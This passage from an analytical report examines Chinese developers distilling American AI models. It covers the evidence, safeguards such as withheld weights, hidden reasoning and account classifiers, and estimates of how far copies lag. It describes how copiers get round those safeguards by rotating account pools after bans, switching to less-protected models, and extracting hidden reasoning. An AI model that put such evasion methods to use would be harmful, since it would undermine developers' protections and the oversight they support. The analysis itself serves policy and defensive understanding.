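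The US government announced tighter limits on chip sales to China on 16 November. The limits affect distillation only indirectly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of computing power, so tighter limits could give them more reason to copy. Anthropic argues that the limits also restrict copying, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

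### What the public evidence supports

Some Chinese developers have published papers about training their models on answers from American models. Reuters found the practice in a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and concluded that it had spread from universities into industry. Some of this work involved a few thousand answers and no reported deception, so it does not confirm the accusations of fraud.

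The evidence for the covert campaigns comes mostly from the companies that say they were targeted. Anthropic says it traced them through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Its claims are detailed and plausible, but it has not published the records. It also competes with the firms it accuses and supports the chip restrictions that the accusations help to justify.

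The joint advisory adds support from three government agencies, though they may have relied partly on the companies' own data. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies estimate billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, were obtained through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic alone counts about 190 million exchanges, so the agencies' figure for requests is at best a loose minimum.

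The advisory's boldest claim, in a passage CyberScoop quotes, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. A count of requests cannot establish that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much the practice matters to China's AI sector. Proving the claim would take training records, or an experiment that trained the same model with and without the American models' answers.

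### Withheld weights

Withholding a model's weights is the closest equivalent of withholding the F-35's source code. Customers can use the model fully without its weights, and no amount of ordinary use will reveal them. But a rival with a fighter's source code would still have to build the aircraft, whereas a thief with a model's weights could run the model as soon as they were loaded onto enough chips. Theft of the weights would therefore cut *c*, the copying time in the copier's lag, almost to zero.

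Distillation copies a model's behaviour from its answers and does not need the weights. It resembles studying how a missile behaves, and a good enough imitation of the software's behaviour is most of what someone copying software wants. A model reveals its behaviour whenever it answers, much as the PL-15E reveals its radar signal in use.

### Hidden reasoning and account checks

Hiding a model's reasoning is like putting an opaque coating on a chip. The valuable part still works, but the customer sees only a summary of it or nothing at all. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

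Such protection can fail, as coatings and encryption on chips have. In early July, according to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies, and the same attacks later stopped working. This is better public evidence about protection than most of what exists for weapons, because outsiders both found the flaw and checked the repair.

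Account checks are the equivalent of tamper sensors. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for patterns of large-scale copying, and it can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. It responds to an alarm by banning the account, which is a much smaller loss than a missile erasing its own key but also achieves less, because the copier can open another account. Anthropic says that when it banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's pools, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

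According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has said that early evidence showed its newer safeguards cutting the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. It also reported that extracted reasoning had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is the same range. The company measured this itself and can count only the copying it detects, so if copiers became better at hiding, it could mistake that for a drop in copying.

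A cut of 99 per cent may also leave enough to be useful. It would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 300 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers started from. Their experiment was far more modest than training a commercial flagship model, so this does not show that the safeguards fail. But Anthropic's own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and no one has published a measurement of how much worse a student model becomes when its developer has a tenth or a hundredth of the data.

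Copiers can also switch to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's tighter controls pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. Safeguards on one model therefore do little to slow a rival's copying if a comparable model with weaker safeguards is on sale.

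Restricting who can buy a model seems to have worked better. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. All the campaigns it had found targeted generally available models. But Anthropic might not have noticed a copier who gained access through a trusted customer.

### What honest users pay

All these safeguards also affect honest users. Suppose a company has 10 million honest accounts and 3,500 run by a copier, and its detector wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It will flag 10,000 honest accounts, nearly three times as many as the copier has. Alibaba used roughly 3,500 accounts at its peak, but the other numbers are invented. The company can reduce the harm by asking for proof of identity before banning anyone, but some customers will object to that too.

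A usage limit low enough to hinder the copier would also stop some good customers. At the peak, just over 3,500 accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each, and a large software team sharing one account could plausibly have that many. Hiding the model's reasoning makes it harder for users to check how it reached an answer and for developers to find out why it went wrong.

A more ambitious idea is to change the answers so that they remain correct and readable but work poorly as training data for a copy. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less effective for illicit distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. These aims conflict because customers and copiers receive the same text. A company can degrade the reasoning more safely than the answer, since many users never read the reasoning. A copier who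 notices the change may try to filter it out.

Anthropic's September report lists its safeguards but not how much they weaken a student model or how often they inconvenience honest customers. A useful test would be to train one student on ordinary answers and another on protected ones, compare the two models, and have ordinary users rate both sets of answers. Without such results, the companies' public evidence shows how much copiers collect but not what they can build with it.

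### How far behind the copies are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

Both estimates presumably compare models that outsiders can test, so they cover only *a* + *c* of the copier's lag, *d* + *a* + *c*. They leave out *d*, the one to three months by which public models have recently trailed internal ones. MiniMax took a day to start collecting answers from a new model, so *a* is close to zero for any model on general sale, and nearly all of the four to seven months is *c*. Adding *d* gives a total lag of 5 months (1 + 4) to 10 months (3 + 7) behind the leading companies' internal models.

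| Case | *d* (months) | *a* (months) | *c* (months) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the general skills of a public model | 1–3 | About 0 | 4–7 | 5–10 |
| Copying Anthropic's advanced cyberattack skills, had they gone on general sale on 9 November | 7 | About 0 | 4–7 | 11–14 |
| Stealing the weights of the best internal model on the day it is finished | 0 | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

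The second row assumes that a rival can get those skills only by copying. The third row is hypothetical, and it shows why the security of a developer's own computers matters more than any limit on what customers see.

Five to ten months is short compared with the two to four years the Soviet Union needed for the K-13. But if the whole industry moved at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, five to ten months would bring as much progress as 10 to 19 months did before October 2025.

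The copying itself may take less than four months. If The Information is right about Astra, and if the "1017" in the name of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 stands for 17 October, DeepSeek had a model trained partly on Astra's answers about six weeks after Astra went on sale. This doesn't show whether the new model was as good as Astra. The copier's lag lasts until a copy works as well as the original, which can be long after a student model is finished.

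The measured lags also cannot show how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, because each finished model combines copied answers with the developer's own research, published methods, data and chips. American officials think that access to American models did a great deal to narrow the gap, while people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax. The measurements are consistent with Chinese developers being 12 months behind without distillation, in which case it has saved them between five and eight months, or seven months behind, in which case it has saved them three at most.

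The groups being measured also differ from the set of models accused of copying, since American companies publish open models too, and being Chinese is not evidence of copying. Test scores may overstate a student model's ability, because the campaigns concentrated on coding and reasoning, which many tests measure. A student might then appear four months behind on a test but be much further behind on work the campaigns did not target.

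ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offers the nearest thing to a comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven developers Anthropic has accused. If its models fell steadily behind those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, that would suggest that distillation helps a good deal. But outsiders cannot check the press report of the ban, and ByteDance differs from the two start-ups in size, money and computing power, any of which could hide the effect.
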